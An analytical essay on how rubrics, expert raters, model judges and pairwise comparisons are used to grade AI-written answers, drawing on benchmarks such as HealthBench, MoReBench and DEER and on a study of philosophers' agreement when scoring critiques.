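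To test the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgements on whether responses met particular criteria. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 for criteria that responses met and its F1 for criteria they failed. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But these judgements cover only 34 general criteria on which physicians had reached a consensus, so they are much weaker evidence of how well the grader applies the thousands of criteria that are each specific to one conversation.

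Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and clearer criteria would probably do little to change that. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement but also explained only about 3% of the variation.

*InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, the official successor to HealthBench, as 525 cases in which a clinician consults a model, each with a physician-written rubric. The benchmark adjusts scores for length because longer responses can score higher with automated graders.

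### MoReBench: moral reasoning without one right answer

A medical rubric can draw on established practice, but the 1,000 moral dilemmas in *MoReBench* (2025) have more than one defensible answer. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, which mostly grade a response's reasoning rather than its decision.

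Each rubric has at least 20 yes/no criteria, for a total of 23,018. The experts sorted the criteria into five groups: identifying the relevant considerations (39%), weighing them against one another (24%), helping the person act (16%), reasoning clearly (13%) and avoiding harmful advice (8%). They gave each criterion a weight from −3, for something critically detrimental, to +3, for something critically important. A second expert then reviewed each rubric and could add or edit criteria.

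A response gets 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse. Unlike HealthBench, this scale gives credit for merely avoiding bad content. Negative criteria carry about a tenth of the total weight, so a blank response would get roughly 10. This may help explain why the 14 models tested did best at avoiding harm, where they satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria, compared with 48% for weighing considerations.

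A rubric for dilemmas should not favour one answer. To check this, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning for 30 dilemmas, and other experts write equally good reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of 30 could miss a small bias, but a large one is unlikely. The researchers also tested the automated grader against human experts on 7,176 verdicts. They chose GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which had a macro-F1 of 76% in its weakest category. GPT-5 scored 77% but cost about 80 times as much.

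Length was a bigger problem. The researchers graded the reasoning that models wrote before their final answer, and in three of five model families the smallest model scored highest. They suggest that small models spell out more steps and so happen to satisfy more criteria. A second version of the benchmark therefore multiplies each model's score by 1,000 and divides by the average length of its reasoning in characters. The largest model then came first in four of the five families. But this correction penalizes useful reasoning as much as padding. A model that scores 60 with an average of 2,000 characters drops to 30, below a model that scores 40 with an average of 1,000, even if the extra characters improved the argument.

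### DEER and the value of expert guidance

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 101 rubric items to judge long reports on every task. The items are based on 80 published standards for reports and research in 20 fields. For the 50 tasks, specialists rewrote questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, as requests for a report. A model judge scores each item from 1 to 10. A separate program checks the report's factual claims against its sources, including uncited claims that rely on a source cited earlier.

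The specialists also wrote guidance for each task, listing what an adequate report on that subject should contain, and another specialist in the same field reviewed it. The rubric items list the qualities the judge should look for in any report, and the guidance describes what those qualities require in a report on the given subject.

Han and colleagues collected two expert ratings of each of 45 reports and compared them with the scores of five model judges. They added the parts of the method one at a time. The last column shows how closely the five judges agreed with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

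| What the judge received | Pearson correlation with experts | Spearman (rank) correlation with experts | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an overall score | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| + broad dimensions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| + 101 rubric items | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| + expert guidance | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The Pearson correlation between experts was 0.81. When the judges scored 101 separate items, they agreed with the experts no better than when they gave a simple overall score, and they agreed less with one another. Their agreement with the experts improved when they were given the guidance. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 45 reports, but they suggest that the judges mainly lacked knowledge of the subject, which a longer list of general qualities doesn't supply.

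The separate scores are still useful for identifying a model's weaknesses. For example, GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 8.0 for format and style but 5.5 for fulfilling the request.

### Rubrics written by models

Writing such guidance takes experts' time, so it would help if models could do it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,147 pairs of responses. They chose many of the pairs because the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Each judge picked the better response without a rubric, then with a rubric it had written itself, then with one written by human annotators. The table shows the percentage of correct picks for some of the judges.

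| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% when it sampled more rubrics of its own, but reached 75% with just two criteria from the human rubric.

In one example of what the models' rubrics lacked, a user asks what 120,000 will come to in savings over 30 years but gives no interest rate, so the question can't be answered as asked. The human rubric credits a response that asks for the rate. The model's rubric sensibly checks the arithmetic, but it therefore favours a response that assumes 3% and calculates correctly.

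The gap of 22 to 28 points may overstate how much worse models are at writing rubrics. Two annotators drafted each human rubric independently, a senior reviewer merged the drafts, and the team spot-checked the results against other responses. The models' rubrics went through no such review. Zhang and colleagues also call 54% to 76% of the model-written criteria hallucinated because they matched nothing in the human rubrics, but some may have been reasonable criteria that the humans left out.

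Models write better rubrics with help from experts. In *RubricRAG* (2026), the rubrics that models wrote without examples were quite unlike those of experts, but giving the models examples from similar questions brought their rubrics closer. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares automatic methods in finance. Most named the right topics but left out the values that a correct answer should give, so a criterion like "states the company's debt" would accept any figure. The paper's own expert-guided method included the values more often. *Rubricon* (2026) presents another automatic method but still recommends that experts always review the results.

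A language model may not reliably find the faults in a rubric before it is used. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways, such as deleting or merging criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the type of damage, or its absence, in only 56.7% of cases, and recognised just 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier identified the damage 75% of the time, but it used measurements of how each damaged rubric differed from the original, which a designer with one faulty rubric would not have.

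### Insights that the author did not foresee

The main objection to rubrics, even those written by experts, is that the author lists the merits of a good answer before reading any, so the list can't include an idea the author never had. Suppose the bus rubric gives 3 points for "says that parking already costs more than the fare". Critique F defeats the same assumption with a different fact, that the last bus leaves at five, but would get none of those points. A critic who mentions parking in passing, without seeing why it matters, might get all three.

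A related complaint is that rubrics favour coverage over judgement. A good critic may make only the one point that settles the matter, but a checklist gives no credit for leaving out the rest. HealthBench puts 39% of its criteria under completeness. Physicians who answered its questions without AI scored only 0.13, and those who wrote responses for Zheng and colleagues met about a third of the criteria. These doctors may have been busy and left out things that patients needed to know. That explanation fits MoReBench less well, because its researchers asked experts for high-quality reasoning of about 500 words, and the experts' reasoning still scored only about 0.54. Either these experts reasoned well below their ability, or the rubrics require more than a good short argument contains.

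One remedy is to write criteria about what a passage does instead of what it says. "Gives a reason that defeats the key assumption" credits parking charges, bus timetables and any other reason that does so. Opposite conclusions scored evenly in MoReBench, which shows that a rubric can accept more than one good answer. In DEER, however, general items did little until specialists added the expected content. A criterion about function still leaves the grader the hard part, deciding whether the reason really defeats the assumption, so it can credit an unforeseen insight only if the grader recognises it.

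Anchored examples might help with that by giving a grader something to compare a new critique with, such as one critique that experts scored 0.3 for strength and another they scored 0.8. Essay grading offers some indirect support. In *iRULER* (2026), a model judge with a structured rubric matched two writing tutors' total scores better than one with plain-text criteria (weighted kappa of 0.88 versus 0.76). This shows that spelling out a standard can help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of examples.

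Another remedy is to keep an overall score beside the parts, as Cooper and colleagues do, so that a grader can credit something the list omits. *R2-Write* (2026) likewise scores open-ended writing on task-specific criteria and separately on general quality. In DEER, the plain overall score did about as well as the 101 items, so it isn't obviously a worse guide. But length and polish have the most influence on overall impressions. Zhang and colleagues picked their pairs partly to exploit this, and several judges without a rubric did no better than guessing on them.

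The most direct solution is to revise the rubric after reading some responses. *CriticGen* (2026) tests rubrics that a model writes after seeing the response. Human raters scored these 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.33 for fixed rubrics. But the rubric's author may adjust the criteria to suit a response they already like. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' annotators worked from the instructions alone. A designer can reduce the risk by revising the rubric on a sample of responses, then freezing it and grading every response from scratch.

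*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the revision. One model writes a response that satisfies every criterion but is seriously flawed. For example, if the rubric requires only the capital of France, the model can name Paris but place it in Asia. Another model then revises the rubric so that the flawed response loses points, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. This raised average accuracy at picking the better of two responses from 70.1% to 77.1% across nine test sets. When the first model wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric, accuracy reached only 72.8%.

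This procedure finds bad responses that score too well, which matters a great deal when developers use rubrics to train models. Critique F is the opposite case, a good response that scores badly. To find the missing criterion, someone would have to look through the low-scoring critiques for one that deserved a higher score.

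## How far experts agree

Researchers test rubrics and model judges against experts' scores. These tests mean little unless experts can judge arguments on unsettled questions and would give them similar scores. Cooper and colleagues built LMCA on the thesis that they can. To check this, up to six people rated the same critiques, discussed their scores for hours and then revised them.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

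The thesis combines four claims:

1. On philosophical questions, judging an argument is less contentious and subjective than judging a conclusion.
2. Judging is easier when the argument comes with context, meaning the existing arguments, claims and theories around it.
3. It is sometimes easier to score one dimension of an argument, such as centrality, than its overall quality.
4. Judging arguments helps people make progress on conclusions.

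Cooper and colleagues concede that the claims about judging are hard to justify in theory, so they appeal to experience. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides of a debate often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mainly teach arguments. But people can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about how good it is. Two lecturers might both teach the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. One may think it refutes utilitarianism, while the other thinks it only shows that moral intuitions are unreliable.

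Raters also can't always avoid judging the conclusion. For example, a critic may respond to a position that depends entirely on God's existence by simply denying that God exists. The rubric gives bare disagreement a low score, but a rater still needs a view on whether God exists to score the denial for correctness. If the critic adds an argument, the rater's view may influence the strength score too.

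A similar problem arises with *intuition pumps*, invented cases meant to draw out an intuition. Under the rubric, raters should combine their own reaction with a guess at what the average person would find intuitive. But a person's reaction to a case often matches their view of the conclusion, either because they based that view on such reactions or because the view shaped how they see the case.

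Context helps people judge an argument when it shows what the author has already considered, such as whether a utilitarian author limited her view to finite cases. But the choice of context can favour one side. For example, a position is harder to attack when it comes with the standard replies to its critics.

Scoring separate dimensions removes some disagreements but creates others. LMCA's raters often divided the same damage differently between centrality and strength. Many of their large disagreements about correctness arose only because a rater, estimating by eye, had misjudged how much of a critique was true.

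In support of the fourth claim, Cooper and colleagues observe that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by constructing and considering arguments. But there can be good arguments for false conclusions. Suppose the council collects ten objections to free buses and grades every one correctly. It may still make the wrong decision if nobody has looked for arguments in favour, or if free buses would cut traffic for a reason that no one mentioned. The council can't work out from the grades alone how to weigh the arguments together or what is missing.

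Some arguments also contain an error that judges can't locate. Researchers who study debates between AI systems call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Cooper and colleagues think it matters at least as much in philosophy as elsewhere, and they included the clarity score partly to address it. But raters can all overlook a mistake in a clear argument, and they may then agree on a high score.

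### Fifty-two critiques, before and after discussion

A study of agreement can therefore test whether people give the same argument similar scores, but not whether good judges of arguments reach true conclusions. Cooper and colleagues randomly picked 52 critiques of 19 positions. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden rated the first 23.

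At first, the raters could not see each other's scores. They then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, spending 7 to 8 hours in two meetings and some more time in writing. They were told to revise a score only because of a consideration about the critique or the position, not just because others disagreed.

The team measured disagreement with a weighted average of the differences between two sets of scores. If Δ is the size of the difference on an item, then

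distance = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

The weights add up to 1, so two raters who differ by 0.1 on every item are 0.1 apart. For critiques so unclear that the other scores mean little, a different formula uses only the overall and clarity scores, weighted equally.

The table shows how far the raters were from the group's average final scores. Each range runs from the closest rater to the furthest.

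| Critiques | First ratings | Final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 that all six people rated | 0.064–0.149 | 0.044–0.065 |
| All 52 | 0.081–0.127 | 0.058–0.069 |

On the full set, every rater's first scores were closer to the final average than those of GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 comparison, whose distance was 0.169. This comparison slightly favours the human raters, because their own final scores make up the average. With four raters, a rater's distance from the average on any one score is three quarters of their distance from the average of the other three, so a final distance of 0.06 from the group average corresponds to about 0.08 from the average of the other three.

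A simpler measure is the average difference between two people's scores. Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 critiques, in and outside this exercise, and his scores differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average. Kastner's differed from hers by 0.159 on 127 critiques, and Nguyen's by 0.151 on 103.

Large initial disagreements most often arose because raters interpreted the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critic must supply to refute a position. Sometimes they disagreed about whether a line of argument was basically right. Discussion reduced the vast majority of the large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters.

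That is a loose standard, since scores of 0.35 and 0.65 would meet it. The raters sometimes found no concrete reason for gaps of this size in the middle of the strength scale, from about 0.2 to 0.8, but they could usually explain differences near the ends, such as 0.01 against 0.1. Users of the dataset can therefore trust a verdict that a critique is worthless more than a difference between 0.4 and 0.6.

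The raters held opposite views on whether one critique's conclusion was correct, but after discussion they largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This directly supports the thesis, though a single case doesn't show how often such agreement occurs. A more systematic test would record each rater's view of the conclusion beforehand and check whether it predicts their score.

### Freedom and housing quotas

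Three large disagreements survived the discussion. In one, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible. The other two concerned freedom and housing.

The position on freedom is that a lack of money makes people less able to use their freedom, but not less free, because people become unfree only when someone else actively interferes. Freedom therefore depends on how other people brought about someone's situation. The critic imagines two people without legs. One was born that way, and the other was a newborn when the government picked them arbitrarily and had their legs removed. Under this position, only the second person is unfree to walk. The critic finds this counterintuitive, because both live with the same constraint and neither could do anything about it.

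The position on housing is that every residential district should match the country's ethnic proportions, and that the state should enforce this with public-housing quotas and, if they fail, relocate households with fair compensation. The author argues that where people live controls their access to schools, transport and credit. The critic replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override that right even to make society more equal.

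All four people whose scores appear in the paper gave both critiques a centrality of 1. Their other scores varied widely.

| Rater | Freedom: strength | Freedom: overall | Housing: strength | Housing: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Alexander Kastner | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

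Oesterheld was the most generous rater of one critique and the harshest of the other, so adjusting for each person's general severity would not remove these differences. On the freedom critique, Cooper also gave 0.34 for correctness, while the others gave at least 0.90. By the team's formula, she and Oesterheld were 0.40 apart, nearly three times their average distance.

The freedom dispute is the harder case for the thesis. A defender of the position can say that the example gives exactly the right result, because "unfree" indicates that a government did this to one of the two people. Someone who finds that reply natural will find the critique weak, and probably already leaned towards the position. In that case, judging the argument is hardly easier than judging the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found that such disputes caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation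 did, but they accept that the result might have differed with other raters.

In the housing case, the raters disagreed about how far the author had already taken the objection into account. The author proposes to compensate relocated households, and so must know that people mind being moved. But the author never weighs the right to choose one's neighbours against equality, and may have overlooked how much that right matters. Adding a sentence such as "Equal schooling matters more than choosing one's neighbours" would have shown that the author had considered the objection. The critic would then have had to argue that choosing one's neighbours matters more.

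Cooper and colleagues take disputes like this as support for the claim that context makes judging easier. That is plausible, but the exercise did not vary the amount of context. They could test the claim by giving one group of raters the short position and another group a version with more background, then comparing how often raters within each group agree with one another.

### What a small team's agreement is worth

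The four people who rated all 52 critiques also co-wrote the paper. They used their own rubric and hoped to show that such ratings are possible. Their agreement shows that a small group can learn to apply a detailed standard fairly consistently, but it is much weaker evidence that philosophers with different training would give the same scores.

Cooper also rated nearly everything in the dataset. She didn't know which critiques belonged to the exercise, so her ratings in it are better evidence of her usual work than they would be if she had known. The others usually did know, and may have taken extra care.

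Discussion can also produce agreement without improving anyone's judgement. People may defer to a confident colleague or give in because they are tired of arguing, even if told not to. Cooper's scores provide some evidence that conformity was not the main reason the group converged. Before she saw anyone else's ratings, she double-checked the vast majority of her own, and her average distance from the group's final scores fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Most of her movement towards the group therefore came before any group discussion. She also had model judges' ratings, but felt they helped little compared with checking again.

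Cooper's final scores are part of the average and probably stayed close to her checked ones, which weakens this evidence. A stronger test would divide the raters into two groups that discuss the same critiques separately. If both groups moved to the same scores, pressure within a group would be an unlikely explanation for the change. Other researchers can at least study which raters changed their scores and why. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an early announcement of the collection, the data include ratings from before and after discussion, with explanations.

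### Essays, conference papers and research reports

Other panels have agreed much less closely, at least at first sight. The essay readers whom Diederich and colleagues recruited in 1961 had a median correlation of only 0.31 with one another. More than half of the variability in their grades came from random variation or from preferences that only one reader had. The readers fell into five schools of thought, but these did not simply follow profession, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

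An earlier study found that readers were less divided. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, looked for patterns in the correlations between 20 readers' judgments of 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement and three weak groupings that might have arisen by chance.

Scientific reviewers disagree too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge about a tenth of its submissions. Kim and colleagues report that one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021.

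Whether that is bad depends on how many papers the committees accept. Suppose each accepts 50 out of 200 papers, and 25 papers are on both lists. Each committee then rejects half of what the other accepts. If they had chosen at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the other's list. The committees also agree to reject 125 papers, so they agree on 150 of the 200, or 75%. Chance agreement would be 62.5%, which makes kappa 0.33. The same decisions can therefore be reported as 50% disagreement on the papers a committee accepted, 75% agreement on all papers, or a kappa of 0.33.

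In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to compare research reports produced by an automated system. The participants had graduate degrees and relevant expertise, mostly in computer science or AI. Each person judged one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair, and didn't know which method had generated the underlying ideas. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

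If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, the expected figure would have been 50%, but 58% can still reflect clear majorities. Five judges form ten pairs, and if four judges prefer one report and one prefers the other, six of those pairs agree. A panel that split 4–1 on every comparison would therefore have scored only 60%. The figure is also imprecise, because there were so few reports. If one comparison had changed from a 3–2 split to a unanimous choice, the overall figure would have risen by six percentage points.

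The same arithmetic explains why a judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. When five experts split 4–1, a judge who sides with the majority agrees with 80% of them. The model judge that Artiles and colleagues tested agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

It is tempting to rank these panels from best to worst, but their figures measure different things.

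| Study | What people judged | Measure | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diederich and colleagues | Student papers, with no common standard | Median correlation between two readers | 0.31 | 0 |
| NeurIPS, as Kim and colleagues report it | Conference papers, judged by committees | Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | About 50% | About 75% if each accepts a quarter |
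| Artiles and colleagues | Pairs of research reports, with shared criteria | Share of expert pairs who chose the same report | 58% | 50% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Critiques, with a detailed rubric | Distance between Oesterheld's scores and Cooper's first ones | 0.139 | Depends on how widely each rater spreads the scores |

Even two correlations may not be comparable, because a correlation depends on how much the texts differ in quality. Let *Q* be the variance in the texts' true quality and *E* the variance of each reader's errors. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation between two readers is *Q* / (*Q* + *E*). Readers with the same error variance, *E* = 1, would have an expected correlation of 0.8 on a varied set of texts with *Q* = 4, but only 0.5 on a more uniform set with *Q* = 1. Diederich and colleagues used papers from students of widely varying ability, which should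 have made a high correlation easier to reach.

Guidance also affects how far raters agree. Diederich and colleagues' readers had no common standard, while Cooper and colleagues spent hours developing one. To test whether critiques are easier to rate than essays, researchers would have to give the same people equally detailed rubrics for both and measure their agreement the same way.

### Errors and differences of standard

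Raters may disagree because one of them has made a mistake, such as skipping a sentence, misreading a premise or losing concentration after twenty critiques. But they may also both understand a critique and value different things. A rater who cares whether an objection defeats the forecast might give 0.9 to Critique F, which says that the last bus leaves at five. Another might give it 0.3 because everyone in town already knows the timetable. Unless they had agreed on what the score should measure, neither has made an error.

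Averaging helps with mistakes, provided they are independent. If each rater's error has variance *E*, the error in the average of *n* ratings has variance *E* / *n*. The Spearman–Brown formula expresses the benefit as a correlation. If two readers typically correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate panels of *n* similar readers should correlate at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For *r* = 0.31, Diederich and colleagues' median, this gives about 0.69 with five readers on each panel, 0.82 with ten and 0.90 with 20, so a panel can be reliable even when its individual members are not.

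However, the formula treats differences in standards as noise. Suppose half of all readers would give Critique F 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The average of a large panel would be close to 0.6, a score that nobody thinks is right. If three quarters of the readers came from the stricter group, the average would be about 0.45. Adding readers makes the average more stable but doesn't show which standard to use, because that depends on what the scores are for.

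An average score can hide disagreement between experts. The housing critique has a mean overall score of 0.42, close to what Cooper and Nguyen gave it, but Kastner thought it a serious problem for the position and Oesterheld thought it almost worthless. A model judge that gave 0.42 would match the average but not reflect this disagreement. Readers can see such cases when researchers publish the separate ratings.

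One way to detect errors is to have the same person rate a text again later. If their score changes for no reason they can name, the change is probably noise. LMCA contains some repeat ratings. Another way is to point out what a rater missed and see whether the disagreement goes away. Disagreements about what share of a critique was true were usually easy to resolve, as one would expect of mistakes. The dispute about freedom persisted even when everyone knew the arguments, which suggests a difference in intuitions. But people can also cling to mistakes, so a persistent disagreement is not proof of a legitimate difference.

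### Should raters know who wrote the text?

A rater who knows the author may judge the author instead of the text. Hiding the source, as LMCA does, only partly prevents this, because raters often recognise model-written prose. A wrong guess about the source can also bias their judgement.

Such guesses are not always reliable. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* quotes a philosophy professor who, after about 20 minutes with a submission, was completely convinced that AI had written most of it. The journal's editor did not share that confidence. In a comment on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Matthew Braham reports that colleagues who tried to pick out AI-written hotel reviews were right only 53% to 66% of the time. Another commenter scored 75% and pointed out that hotel reviews are short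 and formulaic. Long philosophical texts may well be easier to recognise, but an informal quiz can't show how much easier.

Suspecting that a model wrote a text can also change how people read it. Daily Nous advises referees to pause when they suspect illicit use of AI, because the suspicion may unduly lower their opinion of the paper. One commenter says that before AI, they assumed a difficult passage would make sense to anyone who worked at it, but they no longer trust this when Claude wrote the passage. This could affect LMCA's clarity scores, which depend on what a reader can understand after some effort, because a rater who suspects a model wrote the text may give up sooner.

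Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues that expert authorship is some evidence of a text's quality, even if a language model could have produced exactly the same words. Readers have limited time and can't check every detail, especially outside their own specialism, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention. He thinks human experts reason better than language models and that their choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not be aware of. An expert who merely approves a model's draft thinks less actively than one who writes, and may let an approximate word pass.

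Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but he and his commenters dispute what authorship adds to other evidence. Dale Miller replies in the comments that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence that human authorship adds little. Another commenter objects that published papers vary greatly, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than any referee. Miller agrees that a respected name is informative, but doubts that an unknown human author gives much more reason to read a paper than an AI does.

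Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest when someone is deciding what to read. A rater already has the text and time to examine it, and close reading replaces most of the evidence that an author's name provides. The name is still somewhat useful, because raters can't verify every factual claim and a reliable author's claims are more likely to be true. But if raters lower a critique's score because a model wrote it, researchers can't use the scores to tell whether models have improved. Researchers who want to compare models with people therefore have good reason to hide who wrote each text, even if a busy editor would want to know.

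Some editors' experience fits Schwitzgebel's view that human authorship is a sign of quality. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and journal editor, had suspected AI authorship in about a dozen submissions. Apart from one that he identified too late, he found only one promising enough to send to a referee. Daniel Greco, also a philosopher who edits and referees, had never seen a good paper that looked AI-written. However, they could count only the papers they recognised, and a good paper written with careful AI assistance might not have made them suspicious.

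Both say they would be uncomfortable rejecting a worthwhile paper just because AI wrote it. Greco compares philosophy with mathematics, where a proof is valuable for the understanding it gives readers, whoever found it. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* acted on a similar view when it knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written, as Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, so the article's acceptance doesn't show what Claude can do alone.

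### The AI Philosophy Competition

Easwaran and Greco are among the judges of the first AI Philosophy Competition, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised in 2026 with funding from Forethought Research. The organisers initially named twelve judges, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Herman Cappelen, and said more would follow. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic and had to submit a report on how they produced each one. AI had to generate most of each essay, though entrants could give some guidance.

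The three best essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods. Entries closed on October 31, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

The judges know that AI wrote most of every entry, which could make them harsher or more lenient towards all the essays but gives them no reason to prefer one to another. No entries were written by humans, so first place will not show that an essay is as good as a philosopher's own work. The judges' comments may be more informative about that than the ranking. If the judges score the essays separately before they confer, and the organisers publish those scores, the competition will also provide evidence of how far philosophers agree when they have not spent months developing a rubric together.

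## Choosing the better of two texts

The judges of the AI Philosophy Competition can award its prizes by deciding which essays are better than others, without agreeing on what an essay worth seven out of ten looks like. Many researchers evaluate models similarly. They show people two texts, ask which is better, and work out a ranking from the choices.

### Why comparing can be easier than scoring

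In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think a crime is. He assumed that people's impressions of a crime vary around an average. The closer the averages for two crimes are, the more evenly people split over which is more serious, so the split shows how far apart the averages are. If the difference between the two impressions follows a bell curve and 84% of people pick the same crime, the average difference is one standard deviation of that curve. If 98% do, it is about two.

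Some schools now grade writing this way and call it *comparative judgement*. A teacher looks at two pupils' essays, chooses the better one and moves on to another pair. A computer then combines many teachers' choices into a scale, although no teacher has given a mark.

One advantage is that it no longer matters how harsh a judge is. Omar scored each of the first three bus critiques higher than Ruth did, but they would make the same choice from every pair. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* mentions another reason for using *pairwise preferences*, which is that they avoid a problem with rating scales. Researchers who average ratings assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but raters may not use the scale like that.

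The drawback of comparative judgement is the number of pairs. Marking fifty essays one at a time takes fifty judgements, but comparing each essay with every other takes 1,225. The method is only practical if judges can skip most of the pairs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to fill in the missing pairs is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each text *i* a positive strength γᵢ. The probability that a judge prefers text *i* to text *j* is

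γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose 20 people compare Critique A, about the complexity of transport, with Critique B, about the $4.1 million, and 15 of them choose B. Another 20 compare B with Critique C, about parking charges, and 16 choose C.

- B beat A by 15 to 5, so B is three times as strong. If A has a strength of 1, B has 3.
- C beat B by 16 to 4, so C is four times as strong as B and has a strength of 12.

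Nobody compared A with C, but the model predicts that C would win with probability 12/13, or about 92%.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale from chess. A text's lead in Elo points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of strengths, so C is about 432 points ahead of A. A text with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time.

With more comparisons, usually no set of strengths fits all of them exactly, so a computer looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. If 20 people did compare A with C and only 12 chose C, the fit would be poor, which would suggest that a single number per critique can't describe how people judge them.

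### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two texts doesn't show whether either is good. The Bradley–Terry model can't show this either, because multiplying every strength by ten changes none of its predictions. In a collection of critiques as generic as A, the best would still get a high rating for being slightly less empty than the rest. Allowing ties doesn't solve this, because two critiques can tie whether both are excellent or both are useless. Including a few critiques that experts have already scored for quality would help, as would asking the judge whether either text is good enough to use.

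A choice also doesn't show how much better the winner is. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap from how often judges disagree. If all 20 judges think C is a little better than Critique F, about the last bus, C wins 20–0. The best-fitting ratio of their strengths is then infinite, though no judge thought the difference was large.

A group's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three people rank Critiques C and F and a third, Critique D, which is about the lorries. Ruth ranks them by how well the critic supports the point, Omar by how much damage the point would do, and Ines by how surprising it is.

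| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | C | F | D |
| Omar | F | D | C |
| Ines | D | C | F |

C beats F by two votes to one, F beats D by two to one, and D beats C by two to one. The model can only give all three the same strength and predict an even split for every pair, which is wrong each time. One person's choices can also form a cycle if they use a different standard for each pair.

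The cycle in this example is easy to explain because we know the judges' standards. A table of votes would contain only their choices. If one person preferred C to B because C undermines the forecast, and another because C sounds more confident, their entries would be identical.

### Ranking research reports

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied what researchers can learn from such choices. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a test for systems that search the scientific literature and answer a question with a long report. The questions are real ones about computer science. A *model judge*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four measures and averages them:

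- answer recall, the share of the necessary points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of its paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of its citations that support the claims they are attached to
- citation recall, the share of its claims that the citations fully support

To check these scores, the researchers hired five annotators through the freelancing site Upwork. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree, and all but one specialised in computer science. For each question, an annotator read three reports from different systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes. Two annotators did this for each of 200 questions, which took over 300 hours in total. The three reports on each question form three pairs, so there were 600 pairs.

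The two annotators agreed on 55.0% of the pairs, counting cases where one declared a tie and the other picked a winner as disagreements. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for such cases. But half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, so the 82.9% probably reflects full credit. If so, the annotators picked opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs.

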